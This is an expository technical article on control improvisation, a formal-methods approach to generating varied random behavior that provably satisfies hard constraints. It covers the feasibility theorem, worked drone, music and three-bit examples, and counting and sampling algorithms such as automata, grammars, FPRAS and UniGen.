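# Generating Random Behavior That Provably Satisfies Hard Constraints

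## What it means for random behavior to obey a specification

Some systems must be unpredictable, or at least varied, while following certain rules without exception. A program that generates test inputs for other software should try many different inputs, all in a format the software accepts. A security robot should vary its rounds but never run out of battery. A game-playing agent is harder to predict if it varies its moves, but every move must be legal. Several lines of research develop ways to generate such behavior and prove mathematically that it follows the rules. One of these, control improvisation, comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems precisely and proves things about them.

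In a demonstration on computer scientist Daniel Fremont's project page, a drone patrols five locations from a charging station. It must visit all five, never visit the same one twice in a row, and visit at most three before it recharges. At least 80% of the time, it should visit each location exactly once. No route has a probability above about 1 in 2,000.

The rules about coverage and recharging are hard constraints, which every route must satisfy with probability 1. The preference for single visits is a soft constraint, which must hold with at least a stated probability, here 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the allowed error probability, epsilon. The limit on how often any one route may appear is a randomness constraint, here a cap, rho, on the probability of each route. A randomized algorithm that meets all of these constraints is called an improviser.

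The figure of 1 in 2,000 comes from counting the efficient routes. A route with no wasted visits takes the five locations in one of 5! = 120 orders. It must also include trips to the charger so that no stretch contains more than three visits, and there are 13 ways to do that, which makes 1,560 efficient routes. Together they must have at least 80% of the probability. If they share it equally, each gets 0.8/1,560, or 1 in 1,950. No algorithm can lower the cap on each route's probability below this without choosing inefficient routes more often. Fremont's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Improvisation* (2019), obtains the smallest possible cap from a formula of this kind.

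Without the soft constraint, almost every patrol could be inefficient. If a patrol may take up to 12 moves, the limit in Fremont's experiments, about 2.3 million routes satisfy the hard rules, and nearly all of them revisit a location. A generator that picked evenly among these routes would be as random as possible, but it would produce an efficient one only about once in 1,500 patrols.

### Traces, automata and policies

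The proof describes each route as a trace, which is a finite sequence of symbols or actions that records one complete run of behavior. If the locations are numbered 1 to 5 and the charging station is 0, the trace 1 2 0 3 4 5 0 records a patrol that visits two locations, recharges, visits the other three and returns to the station. The trace doesn't include what the drone does between stops. When Fremont's colleagues flew the patrol on a real drone, the improviser chose only the order of the stops, and separate software planned a path around the obstacles and the control actions to follow it. The drone completed its patrols without hitting anything. But the proof about recharging applies only to the sequences of numbers, so it ensures that the drone has enough charge only if three visits per charge is a safe limit.

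A specification is a precise description of which traces are allowed. "Patrol sensibly" is not one, whereas "at most three visits between zeros" is.

A specification is often written as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The recharging rule needs five states. Four count the visits since the last charge (zero, one, two or three), and the fifth is a failure state that the machine can't leave. Reading a 0 resets the count, and a fourth visit in a row leads to failure. The trace 1 2 3 4 0 5 0 therefore fails at its fourth symbol, even though the drone recharges later. The rule that the drone must visit every location needs one state for each combination of locations visited so far, or 32 states for five locations. A standard construction runs the machines side by side and accepts only the traces that all of them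 accept.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, after two visits since the last charge, a policy might assign probability 1/4 to each of the three remaining locations and to the charger. Policies matter most when the surroundings can change during the run, in which case the designer also needs a model of the surroundings. One such model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks an action and the next state is drawn at random with known probabilities. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a test drone that shares its airspace with a delivery drone. At each house, the delivery drone appears to flip a biased coin to decide whether to turn around. If the bias is known, the test drone's situation can be modeled as an MDP.

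Entropy is the average surprise of a random outcome, in bits, where an outcome of probability p has log2(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Min-entropy is the surprise of the most likely outcome. On the patrol, the most likely routes are the efficient ones, each with log2(1,950) bits of surprise, so the min-entropy is about 10.9 bits. Capping the probability of every trace at rho is equivalent to requiring a min-entropy of at least log2(1/rho). The drone's ordinary entropy is higher, at about 13.4 bits, if it spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over the millions of wasteful routes.

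### Two shortcuts that fail

Randomly changing a correct plan makes a patrol random, but it can also break a hard constraint. Suppose a drone follows the plan 1 2 3 0 4 5 0 but occasionally replaces a stop with a random one. If the replacement lands on the first 0, the drone makes six visits on a single charge. Making replacements rarer makes this failure rarer, but a hard constraint must hold with probability 1, and no amount of tuning achieves that. A standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial, error and reward) has the same problem. The agent learns that the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff, but it sometimes falls off because it takes some steps at random to keep exploring.

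Patching random behavior to satisfy a constraint tends to make it more predictable. Fremont considers a drone that wanders at random and switches to a "return to base" mode when the battery runs low. The switch fixes the safety problem but could compromise the unpredictability that wandering was meant to provide. An observer who can estimate the charge knows when the drone will head home and where to wait for it.

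The other shortcut is to give the rules to an existing synthesis tool. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes synthesis as automatically constructing a controller from a specification and a formal model of the system, so that the controller behaves correctly whatever the environment does. This fully solves the safety problem but doesn't provide variety, because many synthesis algorithms return a single policy, often a deterministic one. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) describes a surveillance drone that has to avoid a second drone. Existing tools can find a strategy that always succeeds, but if the second drone behaves the same way each time, the first may fly the same route each time, and a third party can learn it. This repetition is unnecessary whenever the drone has many other ways to do its job.

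Some solvers return randomized strategies, and some specifications require them. In those cases the randomness is a by-product of meeting the other goals, and the user has no general way to ask for a given amount of it.

### A property of the distribution

A randomness requirement can't simply be added to the specification next to "recharge after three visits" and handled with the same tools, because an automaton checks one trace at a time and a single trace doesn't show whether it was chosen at random. The route 1 2 0 3 4 5 0 could come from Fremont's improviser or from a drone that always flies that route. In *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022) describe a randomness constraint as a property of the distribution of behaviors and say that existing specification languages, even those designed for probabilistic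 systems, have no concise way to express it.

The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, distinguishes a random process, in which chance decides the outcome, from a random product, which is a sequence that looks disorderly, whatever produced it. The two usually occur together, but a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, and a process with no chance in it can produce a patternless sequence. For a patrol, the process matters, because a schedule that repeats every night is easy to learn even if it looks erratic.

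One consequence is that the drone's logs can't prove that a randomness constraint holds. They provide only statistical evidence, so a guarantee has to come from analyzing the generator. For example, if no route has a probability above 1 in 1,950, the chance that some route appears twice in ten patrols is at most about 2%. A repeat within the first ten flights would be good grounds for suspicion, but it wouldn't violate the constraint.

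Soft constraints fall between the two. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) points out that any single trace either satisfies the soft specification or doesn't, whereas the soft constraint concerns how often traces satisfy it. A drone can visit location 3 twice on one patrol without breaking any rule, but it would violate the soft constraint if it did so on half of its patrols.

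### Why anyone wants randomness

Fremont and Seshia give three reasons to want a system to behave randomly: variety, robustness and unpredictability. These reasons can call for different measures of randomness.

Fuzz testing feeds a program many generated inputs in the hope that one of them triggers a bug, so the inputs need to be varied. A cap on the probability of each input is of limited use, since a generator can respect the cap and still never produce the input that crashes the program. The 2017 paper by Fremont and colleagues therefore also allows a floor, lambda, on the probability of each trace. With lambda above zero, every allowed test has some chance of being generated. The paper contrasts this with music, where a cap is enough because it doesn't matter if some melodies never appear, as long as none appears too often.

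The cap limits an observer's chance of guessing the whole route in advance, but the observer may not care about the whole route. In an example from Gittis and colleagues, a robot can pass through either of two rooms, with a million possible paths through the larger room and a thousand through the smaller one. If the robot chooses evenly among all the paths, no single path is likely, but it enters the larger room 99.9% of the time. An intruder who only needs to know which room to avoid can guess correctly almost every time, so the robot needs to randomize its choice of room.

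Synthesis tools work on idealized models, so a policy that relies on a quirk of the model may do badly in the real world. Spreading out the policy's behavior makes it more robust to errors in the model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a form of entropy for this purpose, on the grounds that it correlates strongly with robustness in reinforcement learning. Fremont's thesis gives the example of a scheduler for a small power grid, which can use randomness to protect against failures that would otherwise occur together.

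Fremont adds a fourth reason, realism, which fits none of these measures. A lighting controller that makes an empty house look occupied should switch lamps on and off the way a person would. More entropy would make it less realistic, because few households turn on the kitchen light at times spread evenly over the night. The controller should instead match a particular distribution, and that goal led to Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes.

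### Origins in jazz

The name "control improvisation" comes from music. Sanjit Seshia and David Wessel conceived the idea at Berkeley in 2013, and its first application was a program that improvises jazz solos. In *Machine Improvisation with Formal Specifications* (2014), Donzé, Valle and colleagues wanted variations on a given melody that listeners would recognize, that differed from run to run, and that never broke the harmonic rules.

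The program starts with a factor oracle, an automaton built from a reference melody. For the four-note melody b b a c, the oracle has five states in a row, and the direct transitions from each state to the next play the melody in order. Forward transitions skip ahead, and backward transitions return to an earlier state without playing a note. Taking only direct transitions replays the original, while playing b, skipping to a, playing c and then jumping back to the start recombines fragments of it. The program takes each direct transition with probability p and divides the remaining probability among the jumps, so p controls how far the solo strays from the melody.

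A factor oracle has no rules of harmony, so Donzé and colleagues ran it alongside automata that encoded them. One rule required any note outside the current chord and its compatible scale to be short and to lead by a semitone into a note that fits. When the oracle had no continuation that satisfied the rules, the program added one. With p set to 0.8, an improvisation generated without the rules contained several notes that did not fit with anything around them.

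*The Girl from Ipanema* changes key every few bars. In a test where the specification used one key throughout, the program obeyed it but still chose notes that did not suit the chords. Proving that a trace obeys a specification therefore does not show that the specification captures what the music needs. Giving each chord its own scale produced a better fit.

The 2014 definition already had a hard constraint, a cap on the probability of each melody, and a soft limit on how far a melody could diverge from the original. But the method was a heuristic that relied on experiments to find the range of divergence and offered no way to check whether the soft limit and the cap were compatible. In *Control Improvisation*, a paper presented at a conference in 2015, Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014) generalized the problem from music to automata and gave an exact condition for when an improviser exists.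 Their version kept a cap on probability but set no minimum. They considered requiring every allowed trace to have a nonzero probability but rejected the idea as too restrictive. The 2017 version added a minimum probability.

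## Control improvisation and when a generator exists

The 2017 definition by Fremont and colleagues takes seven inputs: two specifications, two lengths and three probabilities. The hard specification H describes what the generator may produce, and the length bounds m and n restrict it to traces of at least m and at most n symbols. Together they determine the set I of allowed traces. The soft specification S picks out a subset of I, the set A of admissible traces. The probabilities are epsilon, lambda and rho. An improviser takes no input, finishes in finite expected time, and outputs a trace w from a distribution D with these properties:

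- Hard constraint: w is in I with probability 1.
- Soft constraint: w is in A with probability at least 1 − epsilon.
- Randomness constraint: lambda ≤ D(w) ≤ rho for every trace w in I.

For the patrol drone, H combines the rules about coverage, recharging and not repeating a location, and S accepts the routes that visit each location once. The parameters are n = 12, epsilon = 0.2, lambda = 0 and rho = 1/1,950. A problem is feasible if some distribution has all three properties.

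The cap on each route's probability forces the drone to fly inefficient routes some of the time. With at most 1/1,950 each, the 1,560 efficient routes can hold only 80% of the probability, so the other 20% has to go to inefficient ones. The soft constraint never requires an inefficient route, because it sets only a minimum probability for efficient ones. If the cap were 1/1,000, the improviser could choose among the efficient routes alone.

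Fuzz testers need the floor lambda for coverage, while musicians need only the cap rho. Either bound can force a uniform distribution. If I has N traces and the cap is 1/N, each trace must have probability exactly 1/N, because the N probabilities add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/N. A floor of 1/N has the same effect. Uniform random sampling, a standard method in software and hardware testing, is therefore a special case of control improvisation.

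Fremont and colleagues also mention another randomness constraint, a minimum distance between generated traces. They left it out because it requires a measure of how different two traces are, which not every application has. As a result, under the cap, two nearly identical traces count as fully distinct. The efficient patrols use only 120 visiting orders, so for someone who cares only about the order of visits, each order has a 1 in 150 chance, not 1 in 1,950. Gittis and colleagues later extended the definition with floors and caps on labels, which are features of a trace, and with a bound on expected cost.

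### Why traces have a maximum length

The 2015 version of the problem had no length bounds, so an automaton with a loop can accept infinitely many traces. Fremont and colleagues showed that if infinitely many traces are admissible, an improviser with zero error exists for any positive cap on the probability of a single trace. It can choose uniformly from a large enough finite set of admissible traces.

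The problem has no solution if infinitely many traces must each have probability at least lambda, with lambda above zero, because the total would exceed 1. Van de Glind (2023) points this out in *Control Improvisation for infinite regular languages and feature-based parameters*.

A generator can still reach every member of an infinite set if the probabilities shrink toward zero. In *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a generator for the natural numbers that flips one coin to decide whether to continue and another to choose the next binary digit. It can produce any number, but it rarely produces long ones. They prove that a generator can cover a set in this way exactly when some program can list the set's members one by one. For example, no generator can cover all pairs of a program and an input on which the program runs forever, although such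 pairs would be useful for testing a termination checker.

Much current testing work aims for this kind of coverage without stating a minimum probability. In *The Search for Constrained Random Generators*, Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues (2025) automatically build generators that provably can produce every valid input and nothing else. They leave the probabilities for a later tuning step, so their proof guarantees the hard constraint and some chance for each valid input, but doesn't cap that chance. One of their examples generates binary search trees, which keep numbers in sorted order, and starts by choosing between an empty tree and a tree with at least one number. If that choice is a fair coin flip, half of the test inputs are empty trees.

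### The feasibility theorem

With bounded lengths, I and A are finite. Fremont and colleagues proved that the existence of an improviser then depends only on their sizes, |I| and |A|. An improviser exists exactly when all of these inequalities hold:

- 1/rho ≤ |I|. There are enough allowed traces to hold all the probability without exceeding the cap.
- |I| ≤ 1/lambda. There are few enough allowed traces for each to receive the floor.
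- |A| ≥ (1 − epsilon)/rho. There are enough admissible traces to hold their required share without exceeding the cap.
- |I| − |A| ≤ epsilon/lambda. There are few enough inadmissible traces for their floors to fit within the allowed error.

If lambda is 0, the inequalities that contain it hold automatically.

To prove that the inequalities are necessary, suppose an improviser exists. The probabilities of the traces in I sum to 1, and each is between lambda and rho, so lambda|I| ≤ 1 ≤ rho|I|. The traces in A have total probability at least 1 − epsilon, and each has probability at most rho, so rho|A| ≥ 1 − epsilon. The allowed traces outside A have total probability at most epsilon, and each has probability at least lambda, so lambda(|I| − |A|) ≤ epsilon. Dividing by rho or lambda gives the list above.

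To prove that they are sufficient, Fremont constructs an improviser. It should favor admissible traces, so he first gives every inadmissible trace the least it can have, lambda, and spreads the rest of the probability evenly over A. This may put the admissible traces above the cap. If so, he lowers each of them to rho and spreads what is left evenly over the inadmissible traces. In both cases the inadmissible traces receive a total probability of

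e = max(1 − rho|A|, lambda(|I| − |A|)).

The hard constraint holds because only traces in I have nonzero probability. The soft constraint requires e ≤ epsilon. This holds because rho|A| ≥ 1 − epsilon and lambda(|I| − |A|) ≤ epsilon, so both terms of the maximum are at most epsilon.

Each admissible trace has probability (1 − e)/|A|. Since e is at least 1 − rho|A|, this is at most rho. For the floor, there are two cases:

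- If e = 1 − rho|A|, each admissible trace has exactly rho, which is at least lambda.
- If e = lambda(|I| − |A|), then 1 − e = (1 − lambda|I|) + lambda|A|. The bracket is not negative, because lambda|I| ≤ 1, so each admissible trace has at least lambda.

Each inadmissible trace has probability e/(|I| − |A|). Since e is at least lambda(|I| − |A|), this is at least lambda. The cap again takes two cases:

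- If e = lambda(|I| − |A|), each inadmissible trace has exactly lambda, which is at most rho.
- If e = 1 − rho|A|, then rho|I| ≥ 1 implies that e ≤ rho(|I| − |A|), so each inadmissible trace has at most rho.

The improviser never has to draw from an empty set, because e is 1 when no trace is admissible and 0 when every allowed trace is admissible.

No improviser can have a smaller error than e. Each admissible trace has probability at most rho, so the inadmissible traces must have a total probability of at least 1 − rho|A|. Each inadmissible trace also has probability at least lambda, so their total must be at least lambda(|I| − |A|).

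The resulting algorithm needs only two lists, one of the admissible traces and one of the other allowed traces. It selects the admissible list with probability 1 − e and the other list otherwise, then picks a trace uniformly at random from the selected list. If any distribution satisfies the constraints, this one does too.

The lists can be far too long to write out, so practical methods count and sample the traces of an automaton without listing them. For some specifications, even the counts cannot be computed. The 2015 paper allowed traces of any length and any computable test of admissibility, and Fremont and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide feasibility for every problem of that kind.

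### An example with three bits

Fremont and colleagues illustrate the theorem with variations on the binary string 001. The hard specification accepts strings of length 3 without two adjacent 1s, so I = {000, 001, 010, 100, 101}. The soft specification accepts strings that differ from 001 in at most one position, so A = {000, 001, 101}. The string 011 also differs from 001 in one position, but the hard specification excludes it because it has adjacent 1s.

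Let epsilon and rho both be 1/4 and lambda be 0. The cap requires at least 4 allowed strings, and there are 5. The soft constraint requires at least (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 admissible strings, and there are exactly 3. The smallest possible error is max(1 − 3/4, 0) = 1/4. The improviser therefore chooses the admissible list with probability 3/4 and picks uniformly among its three strings, so each has probability 1/4. It chooses the other list with probability 1/4 and picks uniformly between its two strings, 010 and 100, so each has probability 1/8.

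If epsilon is 0 and rho is still 1/4, the problem has no solution. Only the three admissible strings may appear, and with at most 1/4 each, their probabilities add up to at most 3/4 instead of the required 1. The designer has to either raise the cap to 1/3 or accept an error of 1/4.

The table shows the smallest error for several caps and floors, along with the probabilities that the two-list improviser assigns.

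| Cap rho | Floor lambda | Smallest error | Each admissible string | Each other string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

With a cap of 1/4, a floor of 1/8 does not change the distribution, because the improviser already gives 010 and 100 a probability of 1/8 each. Any higher floor takes probability away from the admissible strings. A floor or a cap of 1/5 makes the distribution uniform.

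### Trading strictness for randomness

With no floor, the largest share of admissible traces an improviser can achieve is the smaller of rho|A| and 1. In the patrol example, |A| is 1,560, so every patrol can be efficient if the cap is at least 1/1,560. With a cap of 1/3,120, at most half the patrols can be efficient, and with a cap of 1/15,600, at most a tenth.

The formula also gives the unpredictability a designer gains by tolerating errors. Min-entropy rises by log2(1/(1 − epsilon)) bits, provided there are enough inadmissible traces to share the remaining probability. For the patrol's epsilon of 0.2, that is about a third of a bit. The drone wastes effort on one patrol in five, and in return the chance of guessing its route falls only from 1 in 1,560 to 1 in 1,950.

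Ordinary entropy rises more, from 10.6 to about 13.4 bits, but an observer with a single guess would choose an efficient route, so most of that increase doesn't make the guess more likely to be wrong. If the main threat is someone guessing the route, the patrol's soft constraint could be much stricter with little loss of protection.

When inadmissible traces greatly outnumber admissible ones, the floor has to be low to keep most generated traces admissible. If every one of the patrol's 2.3 million or so allowed routes must be possible while 80% of patrols remain efficient, the inefficient routes have to share a probability of 0.2. The floor can then guarantee each route no more than about a 1 in 11.5 million chance of appearing on a given patrol.

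### Several soft constraints

*Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues, 2015) extended the problem to applications with more than one preference by allowing several soft constraints, each with its own epsilon. One example is a lighting controller that imitates a household's habits while usually staying within energy limits. Fremont's version of the controller has 24 soft constraints.

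Several hard constraints can always be combined into one that requires a trace to satisfy them all. Soft constraints don't combine this way. Suppose the three-bit strings should be close to 001 at least 3/4 of the time and should also end in 0 at least 3/4 of the time, with a cap of 1/4 on each string's probability. Three allowed strings end in 0, namely 000, 010 and 100, so each constraint is feasible on its own, but the two are not feasible together. The required probabilities add up to 3/2, so strings that satisfy both constraints must have a total probability of at least 1/2. The only such string is 000, which the cap limits to 1/4. If both constraints must be satisfied equally often, an improviser can satisfy each at most 5/8 of the time, by giving 000 a probability of 1/4 and each of the other four strings 3/16.

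Feasibility therefore depends on how the sets of admissible traces overlap as well as on their sizes. Fremont knows of no short list of inequalities that determines feasibility, so he uses a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard algorithms can solve. He groups the allowed traces by which soft specifications they satisfy. In the three-bit example, the groups are 000 alone, 001 and 101, and 010 and 100. The group for traces that satisfy neither specification is empty. An improviser can choose evenly among the traces in a group without making any constraint harder to meet, so the program needs only one unknown per group, its total probability. The unknowns must add up to 1 and meet every soft constraint, and a group of size s must have a total between lambda·s and rho·s. If the program has a solution, the improviser picks a group with the probability found and then picks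 a trace from it uniformly at random. With a single soft constraint, the groups are the two lists.

The same method can set a maximum as well as a minimum. To make at most nine tenths of patrols efficient, a designer adds a soft constraint that accepts only inefficient routes and gives it an epsilon of 0.9, which requires at least a tenth of patrols to be inefficient.

With k soft constraints, the method may have to handle 2^k groups. For a small, fixed k, it is efficient if the four basic operations on specifications (intersection, difference, counting and uniform sampling) are efficient. The lighting controller's 24 constraints give about 17 million groups. Fremont thinks a linear program of that size might be manageable, but building a separate automaton for each group would not be. For this application, his thesis instead uses an iterative procedure that learns a probabilistic model from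 recorded appliance use, checks its probabilities and recalibrates it.

A fundamentally faster method for large k is unlikely. Fremont proved that deciding feasibility with any number of soft constraints is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if each specification is a simple finite automaton. His proof turns each clause of the formula into an automaton and sets every epsilon to 0, so the problem is this hard even when no errors are allowed. With nonzero epsilons, his general algorithm takes exponential time, and he left open whether the problem is that hard.

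## Computing the generator by counting and sampling

Fremont and colleagues turn the two-list improviser into a general method for any type of specification that supports five operations:

- Length restriction keeps only the traces of m to n symbols.
- Intersection builds a specification of the traces that satisfy two given specifications.
- Difference builds a specification of the traces that satisfy one specification but not another.
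- Counting gives the number of traces that satisfy a specification.
- Uniform sampling draws one of these traces, each with equal probability.

Length restriction and intersection give specifications of I and A, and difference gives a specification of the allowed traces outside A. The method then counts the traces in I and A, checks the feasibility inequalities and computes the smallest error e. The improviser works like the two-list one, but it samples from these specifications instead of written-out lists.

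Fremont and colleagues call the method efficient only if the construction and the finished improviser both run in polynomial time, meaning that their running times grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If only the construction had to be fast, the method could still leave an exponentially long search to the improviser.

### Counting completions

The simplest way to sample uniformly is rejection sampling, which generates random sequences and discards those that break a rule. It needs no counting, but it is slow when valid sequences are rare. Five of the eight three-bit strings have no adjacent 1s, but only about 1 in 1.4 billion 100-bit strings meets that rule. *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator* (2026) compares rejection sampling with generators tailored to particular constraints. Rejection sampling was faster for sorted lists of four numbers, producing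 1.1 million in the longest run while the tailored generator produced 620,000. For sorted lists of twelve numbers, rejection sampling produced none and the tailored generator produced 12,421.

Counting avoids this waste. The automata in the earlier examples are deterministic, so in any state, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. Each trace therefore follows a single path, and the number of accepted traces equals the number of paths that end in an accepting state. Dynamic programming counts these paths by working backward from the end and storing the number of valid completions from each state. For strings without adjacent 1s, the state only has to record whether the last symbol was a 1.

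| Symbols left | Completions if the last symbol was not a 1 | Completions if it was a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

If the last symbol was not a 1, the next can be 0 or 1, so each entry in the middle column is the sum of both entries in the row above. After a 1, the next symbol must be 0, so each entry in the right column equals the middle entry in the row above. At the start there is no previous symbol, so the middle column applies and gives 5 strings of length three. For strings of 100 bits, a table of about 200 entries gives the exact count, roughly 9.3 × 10^20.

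The sampler uses the same table to build a trace one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol with probability proportional to the number of completions it leaves. An initial 0 leaves 3 completions and an initial 1 leaves 2, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 3/5 and 1 with probability 2/5. The string 001 has probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every string has probability 1/5. If the sampler instead flipped a fair coin whenever both symbols are allowed, 010 would have probability 1/4 and 000 would have probability 1/8.

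For the three-bit improviser with a cap of 1/4, the walk samples from the admissible strings with probability 3/4 and from the other two strings with probability 1/4. The first symbol is therefore 0 with probability 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

Deterministic automata support the other operations too. Running two automata side by side gives their intersection. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of one automaton before running it alongside another gives the difference, and an automaton that counts symbols restricts the length. Fremont and colleagues therefore obtain a polynomial-time method when both specifications are deterministic automata.

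The automata can still be large. For music, Fremont and colleagues limit how often the factor oracle may jump within the last k transitions. An automaton that enforces this limit has to record which of those transitions were jumps, so it needs 2^k copies of the oracle, or 1,024 copies for a window of ten transitions.

### Traces with more than one path

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Such automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. To check that the 20th symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states and a deterministic one needs more than a million.

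The table counts paths, so it counts a trace once for every accepting path. Fremont describes an automaton that accepts only two traces, one with a single path and the other with exponentially many. If the second trace passes through 20 stages with two equivalent routes at each, it has 2^20 paths. The table's total is then 1,048,577 instead of 2, and the sampler draws the single-path trace about once in a million attempts. The output still satisfies the hard constraint, but it is almost completely predictable.

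A better table is unlikely to solve this in general, because the problem is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions when a computer can quickly check any proposed solution, such as counting the ways to make a Boolean formula true. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and computer scientists widely expect that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, so the problem can still be easy for particular automata.

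The proof uses the feasibility theorem to count traces. Suppose the soft specification accepts everything, epsilon and lambda are 0, and rho is 1/N. An improviser then exists exactly when there are at least N allowed traces. Someone who could decide feasibility quickly could therefore find the exact number of allowed traces by binary search on N. For binary traces of length n, this takes about n feasibility checks.

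The problem's difficulty also has an upper limit. If it is quick to check whether a trace satisfies each specification, a computer that could solve #P problems instantly could build the improviser in polynomial time.

### Grammars

A context-free grammar describes traces by rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of others. It can express nesting, such as matched brackets, which a finite automaton cannot track to unlimited depth. Fremont suggests testing an audio player with the grammar of the WAVE file format as the hard specification and similarity to an existing file as the soft one. Every test is then a valid WAVE file, and most resemble the existing file.

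A grammar is ambiguous if some trace has more than one derivation. With the rules "S becomes S+S" and "S becomes 1", the expression 1+1+1 has two derivations, because either plus sign can be produced first. Counting derivations would count the expression twice. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) addresses the same obstacle in computing the probability that a random word belongs to a language. This computation is tractable for unambiguous grammars but #P-hard for a specific language that has no unambiguous grammar, so rewriting the rules doesn't always help.

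Designers of practical grammars often avoid ambiguity because it slows down parsing. If a grammar is unambiguous, dynamic programming can again count its traces. Suppose a rule replaces A with B followed by C. For each way to split 5 symbols between B and C, the number of traces is the count for B times the count for C, each at its assigned length. The sum of these products is the number of length-5 traces the rule produces.

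Fremont and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for an unambiguous grammar combined with a deterministic automaton. They adapt a 1961 construction that labels each grammar symbol with two states: the automaton's state before it reads that symbol's part of the trace and its state afterward. A rule A → B C becomes a set of rules in which the automaton moves from state x to y while reading B's part and from y to z while reading C's part. Since each accepted trace has one derivation in the original grammar and one path through the automaton, it has one derivation in the combined grammar.

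If the grammar is the soft specification, there may be no context-free grammar for the inadmissible traces. The method can still count them by subtracting the number of admissible traces from the total. It does this for each possible next symbol and then uses the same random walk.

The problem is #P-hard when the constraints are two unambiguous grammars, because together they can encode the steps of an arbitrary computation. Each trace that satisfies both grammars then corresponds to one way for the computation to succeed.

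| Hard specification | Soft specification | Exact improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Deterministic automaton | Polynomial time |
| Unambiguous grammar | Deterministic automaton | Polynomial time |
| Deterministic automaton | Unambiguous grammar | Polynomial time |
| Unambiguous grammar | Unambiguous grammar | #P-hard |
| Nondeterministic automaton or ambiguous grammar | Deterministic automaton | #P-hard |
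| Deterministic automaton | Nondeterministic automaton or ambiguous grammar | #P-hard |
| Boolean formula | Boolean formula | #P-hard |

### Approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling

An approximate counter takes a tolerance, tau, and a failure probability, delta. If the true count is N, its answer lies between N/(1 + tau) and (1 + tau)N with probability at least 1 − delta. An almost-uniform sampler gives every solution a probability between 1/((1 + tau)N) and (1 + tau)/N. The two tasks are closely related because approximate counts of completions are enough to guide a random walk that samples solutions.

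Exact counting is #P-hard for nondeterministic automata, but approximate counting takes polynomial time. Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues proved this in *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019) by giving a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). Its running time grows roughly as n^17 m^17 for traces of length n and an automaton with m states. If both are 100, that is 10^68 steps, ignoring constants and the effect of the error tolerance. Listing all of the binary traces of that length would take fewer steps, since there are only about 10^30 of them.

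*Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) reduces the growth to about n^2 m^3, or 10^10 in the same example. The algorithm moves through the automaton one symbol at a time. For each state, it keeps an estimate of how many traces lead there and a random sample of them. A trace may arrive through several previous states, so the algorithm ranks those states and accepts the trace only from the highest-ranked one it can pass through. Each trace then counts once, however many paths it has. A practical implementation still requires more engineering.

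For ambiguous grammars, *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time approximate counter and almost-uniform sampler, settling a long-standing open problem. The running time contains the 15th power of the trace length, so the result is mainly theoretical for now. The counter handles one length at a time, and *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) extends it to all lengths up to a bound by adding the estimates for each length.

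### Sampling with a SAT solver

Some specifications are too large to write out as automata. The rule that a drone must visit every location needs 32 states for five locations but over a billion for thirty. A Boolean formula can express the same rule with one true-or-false variable per location at each step. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a Boolean formula true, can then find allowed traces without building the automaton.

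The formula also has auxiliary variables for the path through the automaton. The sampler treats solutions with the same symbols but different paths as one trace, so this approach also works for nondeterministic automata.

A SAT solver finds solutions but doesn't choose among them evenly. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) addresses this with a sampler called UniGen, which adds random parity constraints. Each constraint selects some of the variables and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true, which splits the solutions roughly in half. Fifteen constraints divide a million solutions into 32,768 cells of about 30 each, small enough for the solver to list every solution in one cell.

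On the three-bit strings, a parity constraint on the first and third bits separates 000, 010 and 101 from 001 and 100. If the sampler always used this constraint and picked a cell by flipping a coin, 001 would have probability 1/4 and 000 only 1/6. UniGen reduces such differences by drawing new random constraints for every sample and rejecting cells that are too large or too small. It proceeds as follows:

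1. If the formula has only a few solutions, list them all and pick one uniformly.
2. Otherwise, estimate the number of solutions with an approximate counter and work out a small range for the number of parity constraints.
3. Add random parity constraints and ask the SAT solver for the solutions in the resulting cell.
4. If the cell has an acceptable size, pick one of its solutions uniformly. If not, try the next number in the range, and report failure if none works.

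Chakraborty and colleagues ran their experiments with a tolerance of 6, for which their formulas give an accepted cell size of 26 to 62 solutions. They prove that UniGen returns a solution at least 62% of the time, and in the experiments it almost always returned one.

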